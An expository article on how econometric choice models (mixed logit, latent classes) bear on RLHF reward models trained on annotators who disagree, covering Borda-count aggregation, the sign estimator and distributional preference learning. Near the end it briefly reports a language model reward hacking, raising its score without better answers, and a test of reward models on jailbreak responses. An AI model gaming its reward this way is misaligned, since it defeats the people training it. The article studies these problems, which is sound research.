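# Mixed logit and latent class choice models in reward modeling for diverse preferences

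## How choice models represent people with different tastes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on people's judgments of its answers. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. From many such picks, developers fit a reward model, a learned function $r(q,y)$ that scores a response $y$ to a prompt $q$ by how much people prefer it. They then train the language model to earn high scores without straying far from where it started. The usual fitting rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives in full, is to choose $r$ so as to minimize

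$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(r(q_k,y_k^{w})-r(q_k,y_k^{l})\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $y_k^{w}$ is the response that won comparison $k$ and $y_k^{l}$ the one that lost. The loss shrinks as winners' scores rise above losers' scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps this loss but drops the separate reward model. In place of $r$ it puts $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, $\pi_0$ the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\lambda$ a constant.

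The loss comes from a statistical model much older than chatbots. Economists, psychologists and transport planners have long fitted it to choices between cars and buses or between brands. Koyejo points out in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that what these fields call utility is what machine learning calls reward. The plain form of the model assumes that everyone has the same tastes; *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists the absence of annotator effects among its assumptions. Econometricians faced the same restriction decades ago and built models that let tastes differ between people.

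### From noisy utility to the logit

In a random utility model, a person picks the option with the highest utility, and utility includes a part that looks random to the analyst. The standard version is

$$U_{nj}=\beta\cdot x_j+\varepsilon_{nj}.$$

Here $x_j$ is a list of features of option $j$ (for a bus, the fare and the travel time; for a chatbot's response, perhaps its length and politeness), $\beta$ holds the taste coefficients, which are the weights a person puts on those features, and the noise term $\varepsilon_{nj}$ is whatever else influenced person $n$'s choice. The logit model also assumes that the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which $\Pr(\varepsilon\le t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$.

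The choice probabilities follow in a few lines, by a route that *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses. Write $V_j=\beta\cdot x_j$ and let $E_j=e^{-(V_j+\varepsilon_j)}$. The option with the highest utility is the one with the lowest $E_j$. If $\varepsilon_j$ is Gumbel, then $e^{-\varepsilon_j}$ follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, so $E_j$ is exponential with rate $e^{V_j}$. It behaves like the waiting time until an alarm clock rings, and among several independent clocks of this sort, the chance that a particular one rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. Hence

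$$P(j)=\frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

With two options, A and B, the logit model reduces to $P(A)=\sigma(V_A-V_B)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing $\beta\cdot x$ with a neural network's score $r$ and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each observed choice gives the RLHF reward model loss. Fitting a reward model is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of a logit.

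Analysts assume Gumbel noise mostly because it gives a simple formula for the choice probabilities. The textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* concludes that they do so for convenience and not because anyone believes that utility has this distribution. Normal noise gives the probit model, which has no such simple formula when there are more than two options.

Train (2003), in *Logit*, a chapter of the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, traces the logit formula to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, without mentioning noise. Anthony Marley then showed that Gumbel noise leads to the formula. In the 1974 paper that introduced the conditional logit to economics, Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that within this set-up the formula requires Gumbel noise. The paper had circulated earlier as a working paper, *Conditional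 Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972).

### What choices never reveal

Adding the same constant to the utility of every option changes no one's choices, so choice data cannot determine the zero point of utility. Econometricians say the zero point is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind collected would not determine it uniquely. In reward modeling, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that people liked the first response more. DPO relies on this freedom. The reward that corresponds to a trained model equals $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

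Choices also don't reveal the scale of utility separately from the scale of the noise, because doubling both the taste coefficients and the noise leaves every choice unchanged. The logit fixes the spread of the noise by convention, so a taste coefficient measures how strong a taste is relative to the noise. Suppose one annotator has a utility difference of 2 between two responses and standard noise, while another has a difference of 4 and noise twice as wide. Both pick the response they prefer with probability $\sigma(2)=0.88$, so their choices don't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. This matters little for predicting choices, but it complicates adding up utilities across people.

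### Red buses, blue buses and irrelevant alternatives

In a logit model, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing options $j$ and $k$ is $e^{V_j-V_k}$, so the odds between them don't depend on what else is available. This property is Luce's axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A well-known example shows how it goes wrong.

Suppose commuters can drive or take a red bus, and they split 50–50. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. If nobody cares about the color, half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each color of bus. The logit model instead predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus, leaving each option with one third of the commuters. It predicts equal shares because the original split implies that the car and the red bus have equal utility, and the blue bus must have the same utility as the red one.

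*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem in language models, where near-duplicate responses are common because the same thing can be said in many ways. The flaw was not pronounced with ordinary pairwise comparisons, but it became serious when each query offered three responses from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. A large majority of the simulated annotators preferred GPT-4's fuller answers to GPT-3.5's terser ones, yet the fitted reward model gave the higher scores to GPT-3.5. This can happen because the majority splits its choices among similar answers. If 70 percent of annotators prefer the fuller style but divide evenly among three such answers, each of the three wins about 23 percent of the time and the one terse answer wins 30 percent. A logit that treats the four as unrelated options has to score the terse answer highest.

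In both cases, people's tastes differ, but the logit can represent those differences only as noise that is independent across options. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, illustrated the solution with a pony and two bicycles. If taste coefficients vary from person to person, and that variation is large compared with the noise, then someone who prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to a second bicycle that differs only in its trim. The noise affects only the choice between the bicycles, so the new bicycle takes its riders from the old one.

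### Averaging the logit over a population

Call the distribution of taste coefficients across the population the mixing distribution, and write $f(\beta)$ for its density. Someone with coefficients $\beta$ chooses $j$ with the logit probability $L_j(\beta)$. The probability for a person about whom the analyst knows nothing further is the average over the population,

$$P(j)=\int L_j(\beta)\,f(\beta)\,d\beta,\qquad L_j(\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\cdot x_k}}.$$

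This is the mixed logit, also called the random-parameters or random-coefficients logit. If the mixing distribution has finitely many points $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_C$, with population shares $s_1,\dots,s_C$, the integral becomes a sum,

$$P(j)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c\,L_j(\beta_c),$$

and the model is a latent class model. Each point is a group with its own tastes, and the analyst never observes who is in which group. Some authors keep the name mixed logit for continuous distributions. Train (2008), in *EM Algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, calls that distinction arbitrary, since a discrete distribution with enough points can imitate a continuous one.

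Two classes are enough to correct the bus forecast. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car by a utility difference of 4 and the other half prefer the bus by the same amount. The population splits 50–50 between car and red bus, as before. When the blue bus is added, car lovers drive with probability $e^4/(e^4+2)=0.965$ and bus lovers with probability $1/(1+2e^4)=0.009$. The average probability of driving is 0.487, which leaves about 0.257 for each color of bus. The population as a whole violates IIA even though every individual in it satisfies IIA exactly.

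McFadden wrote down the mixed logit integral in his 1976 survey and posed an unsolved problem, whether any plausible mixing distribution would give it a simple closed form or at least make it easy to compute. The first models of this kind appeared in two 1980 papers on the car market, one by Boyd and Mellman and one by Cardell and Dunbar. McFadden and Train credit them in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000), which supplied the general theory. ("MNL" is multinomial logit, which allows any number of options.) Latent classes entered choice modeling largely through marketing, where Kamakura and Russell used them in 1989 to divide households into segments by their choice of brand. Train lists Swait (1994) and Bhat (1997) among the later examples. Most such models let the class shares depend on demographics, so that age or income shifts the odds of belonging to each class.

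### One draw per person or one draw per choice

The discussion so far assumes that each person chooses once, but annotators usually judge many pairs. How the mixed logit should treat those judgments depends on whether anyone recorded which annotator made each one.

Panel data consist of several comparisons known to come from the same person. Tastes belong to the person, so the model draws $\beta$ once and uses it for all $T$ of that person's choices. Let $L_{nt}(\beta)$ be the logit probability of what person $n$ chose on occasion $t$. The probability of the whole record is

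$$P_n^{\text{panel}}=\int\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T}L_{nt}(\beta)\Big]f(\beta)\,d\beta .$$

The integral stands outside the product. Pooled data are comparisons without a record of which person made them. The analyst can only treat each one as the work of a fresh stranger, with tastes drawn anew, and the integral moves inside:

$$P^{\text{pooled}}=\prod_{i}\int L_{i}(\beta)\,f(\beta)\,d\beta ,$$

where $i$ now runs over all comparisons in the dataset.

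The two formulas look alike and behave very differently. Take two equally large classes, one with a utility difference of +2 between response A and response B, the other with −2. Members of the first class choose A with probability 0.88, members of the second with probability 0.12. Suppose a person makes this kind of comparison twice, with fresh noise each time. Under the panel formula the two choices agree with probability $0.88^2+0.12^2$, or 0.79. Under the pooled formula each choice is a coin flip and they agree half the time, which is also what a population of completely indifferent people would produce. The evidence that there are two camps lies in people's agreement with themselves, and pooling throws it away. (Whether comparisons of many different pairs could make up for the loss is a harder question, and it matters a great deal for latent class reward models.)

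McFadden observed in 1976 that one person who draws a new utility function before every choice is formally equivalent to a group of people with fixed but different utility functions who each choose once. With only one choice per person, an analyst cannot tell whether tastes vary within each person or between people. If the same annotators supplied several of the pooled comparisons, the pooled formula still gives the correct probability for each comparison, but not for the whole set, because it treats each annotator's related choices as independent.

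### Fitting the models

McFadden's hope for a closed form came to nothing in general, and computers took over. Hensher and Greene (2002), in *The Mixed Logit Model*, describe the usual method, simulated maximum likelihood. For a trial value of the mixing distribution's parameters, say a mean and a variance, the computer draws a vector of taste coefficients, works out the logit probability of the observed choice, repeats this for $R$ draws and averages:

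$$\hat P_n=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}L_n(\beta^{(r)}).$$

With panel data, the estimation procedure multiplies the probabilities of a person's choices within each draw, then averages these products over the draws to get $\hat P_n$. It adjusts the parameters to raise the sum of $\log\hat P_n$ over people, and repeats. $\hat P_n$ is an unbiased estimate of the true probability for any number of draws $R$, and it changes smoothly with the parameters, so ordinary hill-climbing works. However, $\log\hat P_n$ is biased downward, which is one reason to use many draws.

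The analyst still has to choose the shape of the mixing distribution, and Train says every popular shape has a flaw. A normal distribution for the price coefficient extends to both sides of zero, which implies that some people prefer higher prices. A lognormal distribution gives the coefficient the same sign for everyone, but its long tail implies that some people have implausibly extreme tastes. Hensher and Greene warn that mixed logits need very good data and that the available data are often not good enough.

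Latent classes avoid the choice of shape, and a different algorithm suits them. Once the model has class shares and coefficients, Bayes' rule gives the probability that person $n$ belongs to class $c$:

$$h_{nc}=\frac{s_c\prod_t L_{nt}(\beta_c)}{\sum_{c'}s_{c'}\prod_t L_{nt}(\beta_{c'})}.$$

The numerator is the share of the population that is in class $c$ times the probability that such a person would have chosen as $n$ did. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm uses this formula to alternate between estimating who belongs where and refitting each class:

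1. Start from a guess at the shares and coefficients. The coefficients must differ between classes, or the classes will stay identical forever.
2. Compute $h_{nc}$ for every person and class.
3. Set each class's new share to the average of its $h_{nc}$ over people.
4. Fit one ordinary logit per class to everybody's choices, with weight $h_{nc}$ on person $n$.
5. Return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

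The algorithm is appealing because its fourth step needs only standard logit software. Earlier latent class studies had often stopped at two or three classes because direct maximization was so difficult. Train fitted 20 classes with 159 parameters to nearly 10,000 choices among alternative-fuel vehicles in under half an hour. However, the algorithm finds only a local maximum and can become very slow as it gets close, so sensible users run it from several starting points.

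In the two-camp example, membership probabilities can approach 0 or 1 after only a few choices. If someone from the +2/−2 population chooses A once, the probability that they belong to the class that prefers A is $0.88/(0.88+0.12)$, or 0.88. Each further choice of A, on a comparison with the same utility differences, multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4. After three choices of A, the odds are $e^6$ to 1 and the probability is 0.998. A choice of B cancels a choice of A, so two As and a B leave the probability at 0.88. About 68 percent of people in this population would give three matching answers. These figures assume that the class coefficients are known and that the camps disagree sharply on every pair. When the camps mostly agree, a comparison gives much less information about which camp a person belongs to.

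### How much a mixed logit can represent

McFadden and Train proved that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, provided that ties have zero probability and utility is a bounded, continuous function of the options' attributes, the person's characteristics and the random terms. The attributes and characteristics must also stay within bounded ranges, and the number of options must be limited. For any such model and any tolerance above zero, there is a mixed logit whose choice probabilities are within that tolerance of the true ones for every choice set and every kind of person. The proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial with random coefficients and adds a tiny amount of Gumbel noise, which makes the resulting model a mixed logit.

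Train calls the theorem only an existence proof, though practitioners often cite it to justify using the model. McFadden and Train note that it gives no practical guidance on how many polynomial terms or which mixing distribution a good approximation needs. They take some reassurance from simulation studies in which simple mixing distributions, including latent class models with few classes, captured quite complicated patterns of taste. They also warn that identification can fail, because the data may not single out one mixing distribution even when a mixed logit fits the choice probabilities. A mixed probit has the same approximation property. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that the estimated tastes match people's actual tastes.

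The mixed logit that approximates a given random utility model may use any functions of the attributes as its features, whereas applied work usually includes only a few raw attributes. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2023) covers the case where the set of options is finite and the features are fixed. It shows that mixed logit can then approximate every random utility model across choice sets if and only if the options' feature vectors are affinely independent. This means that no option's vector is a weighted average of the others' (with weights that sum to one and may be negative). For $J$ options and $K$ features, the condition generally amounts to $K\ge J-1$.

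The condition fails for three chatbot responses of 100, 200 and 300 words if length is the only feature and utility is linear in it. People can prefer short or long answers, but the middle response's utility from length is always the average of the other two. A constant bonus for the middle response would help, but because the bonus is the same for everyone, it can't rank that response first for half the population and last for the other half. Adding squared length as a second feature meets the condition.

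Linear mixed logits with few features often cannot represent every possible preference ranking, and the resulting errors can be large. Using data on four fishing sites with two features each, Chang and colleagues found that the model could not represent half of the possible rankings. The closest linear mixed logit sometimes missed the true choice probabilities by more than 70 percentage points. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026), a later version of the paper, replaces the fishing sites with four DVDs and again finds that half the rankings cannot be represented. It also gives the example of a hypothetical retailer who must drop one of two titles, relies on the fitted model and drops the wrong one, losing a quarter of the customers.

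A prompt has vastly more possible responses than any reward model has features, so the condition cannot hold for the full set of responses. A model can still describe real people adequately even if it falls well short of reproducing every conceivable ranking, since those include rankings that no annotator holds. More features would help, but each one adds a taste coefficient whose distribution the analyst has to estimate. A normal mixing distribution over 3 coefficients has 9 parameters (3 means, 3 variances and 3 covariances), while one over 100 coefficients has 5,150.

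## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

A standard reward model gives each response one score, whoever the reader is. When annotators have different tastes, fitting the model combines their preferences into that score by a rule nobody deliberately chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified this rule in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the objective they had in mind, or a random slip. In their example, a college admissions chatbot serves users who mostly come from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, matters a great deal to a few users and slightly inconveniences the rest. Most comparisons therefore favor responses without it,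 and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

### Ranking by average win rate

Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons that option $a$ wins against option $b$, across all hidden contexts. The Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate,

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of options and a comparison of $a$ with itself counts as half a win. The name comes from a voting rule under which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward puts options in the same order as their Borda counts. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function flexible enough to give every option any score.

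The reason is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any option's score $r(a)$ makes no difference, which requires

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts if $a$ meets each rival once, and the right side is the actual expected number. Adding the half win to both sides gives $G(r(a))=|\mathcal A|\,BC(a)$, where $G(t)=\sum_b\sigma(t-r(b))$ sums over all options. Because $G$ is the same increasing function for every option, a higher win rate always means a higher score.

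*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO and to annotators who choose with logit noise. It also covers data in which some responses appear more often than others, so a response's win rate is averaged over its rivals in those proportions. The ranking of two responses then depends on how often a third appears. In one example, half the population has utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses and the other half has 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility, but raising the third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent moves the top score from the second response to the first. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not move it back.

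Ranking by win rate can also favor options that nobody likes much. Suppose a third of readers strongly prefer long summaries (utility 4 for long, 1 for medium, 0 for short), a third have the reverse tastes, and a third mildly prefer medium ones (1 for medium, 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But with logit noise, medium summaries get the highest score because they win 50.3 percent of their comparisons with either rival. As in Borda voting, annotators in reward modeling can also sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, for instance by voting against their favorite's closest rival regardless of what they think of it.

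### When the ranking matches average utility

The usual benchmark for a merged score is average utility, the mean over the population of each person's utility for an option. Shirali and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that choices never reveal the zero point of anyone's utility, so adding an arbitrary constant to each person's utility should not change the combined ranking. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, and equal weights are the natural choice. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off group does not meet it. The unidentified scale of the logit remains a problem, because an average of fitted utilities gives more weight to people who choose more consistently.

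The fitted reward ranks options by average utility if hidden context behaves like independent noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues require the gap between an option's utility in a particular context and its average utility to be independent across options, to have the same distribution for each, and to have some probability of being close to zero. Random slips can meet these requirements, but differences in taste usually don't, because someone who likes one long answer more than most people do will probably like other long answers too.

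Without the condition, the ranking can be wrong even when the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility. Suppose option A gives 60 percent of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0, B gives 90 percent of people 3 and the rest 1, and C gives everyone 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. If people always pick the option they prefer, A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, and B beats C 90 percent of the time. The Borda counts are then 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, and B gets the highest score because it beats C so often.

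Comparisons may not contain enough information for any algorithm to recover average utility. Suppose half of one population gains 3 from an option and the other half loses 1, for an average of +1. In a second population, half gains 1 and half loses 3, for an average of −1. If people always choose what they prefer, both populations split 50–50, and no algorithm can distinguish them using comparisons alone. Direct reports of utility would be enough, since least-squares regression on them recovers the average.

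### What noise reveals about intensity

That impossibility proof relies on people never choosing against their own preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that such votes contain no information about how strongly anyone feels, whereas logit choices do. Under logit, a person who gains 3 from the option picks it 95 percent of the time, and a person who gains 1 picks it 73 percent of the time. The option wins 61 percent of comparisons in the population with the +1 average and 39 percent in the one with the −1 average, so the two populations can be told apart from the data.

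With many comparisons from a single person, an ordinary logit would recover that person's utilities up to a constant. *Distortion of AI Alignment* cautions that comparisons from a mixture of unlabeled people may be less informative. A two-group example from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, shows how they can mislead. Suppose 70 percent of people gain 1 from an option, relative to the alternative, and 30 percent lose 4. Average utility is $0.7-1.2=-0.5$, so the option is worse than the alternative. Its win rate is

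$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-4)=0.512+0.005=0.517,$$

and the fitted reward is $\log(0.517/0.483)$, or about +0.07. The minority already votes against the option 98 percent of the time. If its loss were 400 instead of 4, the win rate would fall only to 0.512 and the fitted reward would still be positive. Noise does help here, since noiseless voting would have given the option 70 percent of the votes and a reward of 0.85. It just doesn't help enough to get the sign right.

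A population in which everyone gains 0.07 would produce the same 51.7 percent. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the ranking by average utility, even with logit noise, if people's utilities are unrestricted. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's utilities by $\gamma$, and add indifferent people until only one person in $\gamma$ has any preference. Average utilities stay the same, but as $\gamma$ grows the comparisons become indistinguishable from coin flips. Recovering the ranking therefore requires either an assumption about how tastes vary or some record of who chose what.

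### Why strong preferences count for too little

Aouad and colleagues also describe the standard fit as a weighted average of people's tastes. Assume that utility is linear, $\beta\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the features of a response, and let $X$ be the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison. The fitted coefficients $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb E_X[\sigma(X\cdot b)\,X]=\mathbb E_\beta\,\mathbb E_X[\sigma(X\cdot\beta)\,X].$$

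If $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Omega$, an identity known as Stein's lemma turns $\mathbb E_X[\sigma(X\cdot\beta)X]$ into $\mathbb E_X[\sigma'(X\cdot\beta)]\,\Omega\beta$. Applying it to both sides and canceling $\Omega$ gives

$$b\;\propto\;\mathbb E_\beta[w(\beta)\,\beta],\qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb E_X[\sigma'(X\cdot\beta)].$$

The standard fit weights each person's taste by $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$, the variance of that person's choice, so it gives the most weight to people who are nearly indifferent between the two responses. The weight is 0.25 for someone whose choice is a coin flip and 0.018 for someone whose utility difference is 4. Equal weights would give the average taste.

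With Gaussian features, a person's weight $w(\beta)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\|\beta\|$ when $\beta$ is large, so their contribution $w(\beta)\beta$ levels off at a fixed size. However strong the preference becomes, it counts as roughly one full vote in the person's preferred direction, much as the minority's influence on the win rate has a ceiling in the 70/30 example. Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that people with extremely strong preferences drop out altogether is therefore an overstatement in the Gaussian case.

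The bias can appear even when tastes are symmetric around their mean. For example, if two equally large groups have coefficients $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, and the features are independent standard normals, the groups' weights are about 0.14 and 0.21, respectively. The fitted direction is then about 13 degrees away from the average, $(1,0)$, tilted toward the group with the milder tastes.

### The sign estimator

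The remedy in *The Sign Estimator* is to change the loss. Let $Y$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The sign estimator chooses the reward function that minimizes

$$-\mathbb E\big[(2Y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\big)\big].$$

Each comparison now counts as correct if the preferred response has the higher score and incorrect if the rejected one does, regardless of the margin. The best reward function gives the majority's preferred response the higher score in as many comparisons as possible.

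This recovers average utility if tastes are symmetric, meaning that people's deviations from the average, $\varepsilon$, have the same distribution as $-\varepsilon$. If two responses differ by $t$ in average utility, the first wins with probability $g(t)=\mathbb E[\sigma(t+\varepsilon(x_1)-\varepsilon(x_2))]$, which increases with $t$. Symmetry makes $g(0)$ one half, so the majority prefers the first response exactly when $t$ is positive. Average utility then minimizes the loss, and any other minimizer ranks responses the same way. A mixed logit with a normal mixing distribution and many other models that econometricians use meet the symmetry condition.

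With linear utility, the estimator recovers the direction of the average coefficients, provided feature differences vary continuously, including close to zero. Under somewhat stronger conditions, its error shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. This is slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate of a correctly specified logit, but much faster than the rates of methods that estimate the whole mixing distribution without assuming a shape, which slow as the number of features grows. Minimizing the loss exactly is computationally hard because the loss changes in jumps, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with the smooth curve $2\sigma(\lambda t)-1$ and make it steeper during training by raising $\lambda$ from 1 to as much as 15.

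The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. Given a summary of each persona's answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the persona would prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a vector of 2,880 taste coefficients to each persona's probabilities, treated these vectors as the true population, and simulated choices from them. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average tastes was 63° under standard fitting and 41° under the sign estimator. The estimate disagreed with true average utility on about 12 percent of pairs under standard fitting and 8 percent under the sign estimator. When the researchers increased the variance of tastes across personas twelvefold, these rates rose to 18.2 and 11.2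 percent, respectively.

These tastes were not constructed to be symmetric, so the result suggests some robustness. But it comes from a simulation in which every persona chooses by a linear logit, and the personas were fairly alike, with choice probabilities that differed by 10 percentage points on average.

The sign estimator also beat a latent class method that was given information about which comparisons came from the same persona. This method, an EM algorithm adapted from MaxMin-RLHF, assigned each user to a single group and then averaged the groups' tastes. It did better than standard fitting with two groups, but worse with three or five groups than with two. Aouad and colleagues suspect that splitting the sample made the estimates noisier, or that the algorithm stopped at poor solutions. Each simulated user supplied only five comparisons, which is little evidence for assigning anyone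 to a group. The test also measured only how well each method recovered the population average, whereas latent class models are mainly useful for describing the groups.

The guarantee requires symmetric tastes. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, following the majority puts A first, as average utility does. In the 70/30 example, tastes are skewed, with 70 percent of people 1.5 above the average and 30 percent 3.5 below it. The option wins 51.7 percent of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it above the alternative, the same mistake that standard fitting makes. The Pell Grant case is skewed in the same way, with a small group that cares a great deal, and it is the kind of case that makes people worry about averages.

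Keeping a little information about annotators offers another way forward. Shirali and colleagues note that DPO in effect treats the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$ as if it were $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a person's utility difference and $\bar\Delta$ its population average. A better approximation is

$$\mathbb E[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

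Standard estimators can't recover the variance from anonymous data, but two comparisons from each person are enough to estimate it approximately. If someone from every group judges every pair, a DPO-style loss can find the policy with the best average utility, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. With more than three groups and logit choices, every such loss provably has to discard the pairs on which groups disagree.

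### Scoring each response with a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues took a different approach and stopped insisting on one number per response. Distributional preference learning (DPL) predicts a distribution of utilities for each response, meant to show how its value varies with hidden context. In the Gaussian version, the model outputs a mean $\mu_a$ and a spread $s_a$, and the loss when $a$ beats $b$ is

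$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The categorical version puts probabilities $\hat p(u_i\mid a)$ on a grid of evenly spaced utilities, ten of them in the experiments. Its loss is

$$-\log\sum_{i,j}\hat p(u_i\mid a)\,\hat p(u_j\mid b)\,\Big[\mathbf 1\{u_i>u_j\}+\tfrac12\mathbf 1\{u_i=u_j\}\Big],$$

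the negative log of the probability that a draw for $a$ exceeds a draw for $b$, with ties counted as half.

A summary measure, $r^2$, compares variation between responses with variation caused by hidden context:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)+\mathbb E[s_a^2]}.$$

A low value means that much of the variation in utility comes from factors missing from the model's input. The predicted distribution also allows risk-averse scoring, which ranks responses by a low quantile instead of the mean. At the 0.01 quantile, a Gaussian score becomes $\mu_a-2.33\,s_a$, which heavily penalizes contested responses.

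In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, where annotators had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Because the prompts revealed which objective applied, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reward models without including the objective in the input. For the Gaussian version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combination, so the measure detected the conflict.

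They also took 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Reward model, trained on combined data | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian DPL, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian DPL, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
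| Categorical DPL, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from ranking by a low quantile of the predicted distribution, since ranking by its mean did worse than the standard model. Using a low quantile is risk-averse, which suits this case because one of the conflicting objectives is safety. It would be less suitable for information about Pell Grants, which people also disagree about.

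DPL and mixed logit both let utilities vary, but DPL draws each response's utility independently, while a mixed logit draws a person's tastes once and applies them to every response. Suppose a long answer has a utility of +4 for half the population and −4 for the other half, and a second long answer is better by 1 for everybody. A mixed logit predicts that the second answer wins 73 percent of the time. Gaussian DPL, with means of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 4 for each answer, predicts only 57 percent, because it can pair the first answer's utility for someone who likes long answers with the second's utility for someone who dislikes them. DPL can therefore show which responses people disagree about, but not which people share the same tastes.

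### Pinning down the spread

Pairwise comparisons also leave DPL's means and spreads partly undetermined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Gaussian model's choice probabilities stay the same if you add a constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and spread by the same positive number. Neither change affects $r^2$ or the order of the quantile scores when it applies equally to all responses. But annotators compare responses only within a prompt, so each prompt can have its own multiplier, and the data then don't determine $r^2$ across prompts. With just two responses per prompt, there is only one choice probability from which to estimate a difference in means and two spreads. The rest comes from whatever patterns the model's neural network carries over from other prompts.

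Their solution is to add anchor labels, which record whether a response's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$. If $q_k$ is the probability of exceeding $\tau_k$ and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

For example, with thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower threshold 84 percent of the time and the higher one 50 percent of the time has a mean of 1 and a spread of 2.

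Fang and colleagues trained Llama-3 models on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. Among models trained on MultiPref, one of these datasets, a 3-billion-parameter Gaussian model without anchors scored 73.2 percent on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses. An ordinary logit reward model scored 71.7 percent, and models with anchors scored between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the logit model scored 59.3 percent, higher than anchored models at 56.3 and 58.2 percent. When the researchers trained a language model against the Gaussian model without anchors, it soon began reward hacking, raising its score without giving better answers. The anchored models were more resistant to this.

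It's less clear that the anchored models measure human disagreement. The identification result requires the probability that a response clears each threshold as hidden context varies. In the experiments, an existing reward model or a language model judge scored each response, and two cut-offs turned that score into labels, so the anchors don't directly measure how people's opinions of a response differ. The models without anchors were trained without these labels, so some of the gain may come from the judge's extra information about quality.

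## Latent class reward models and the data they need

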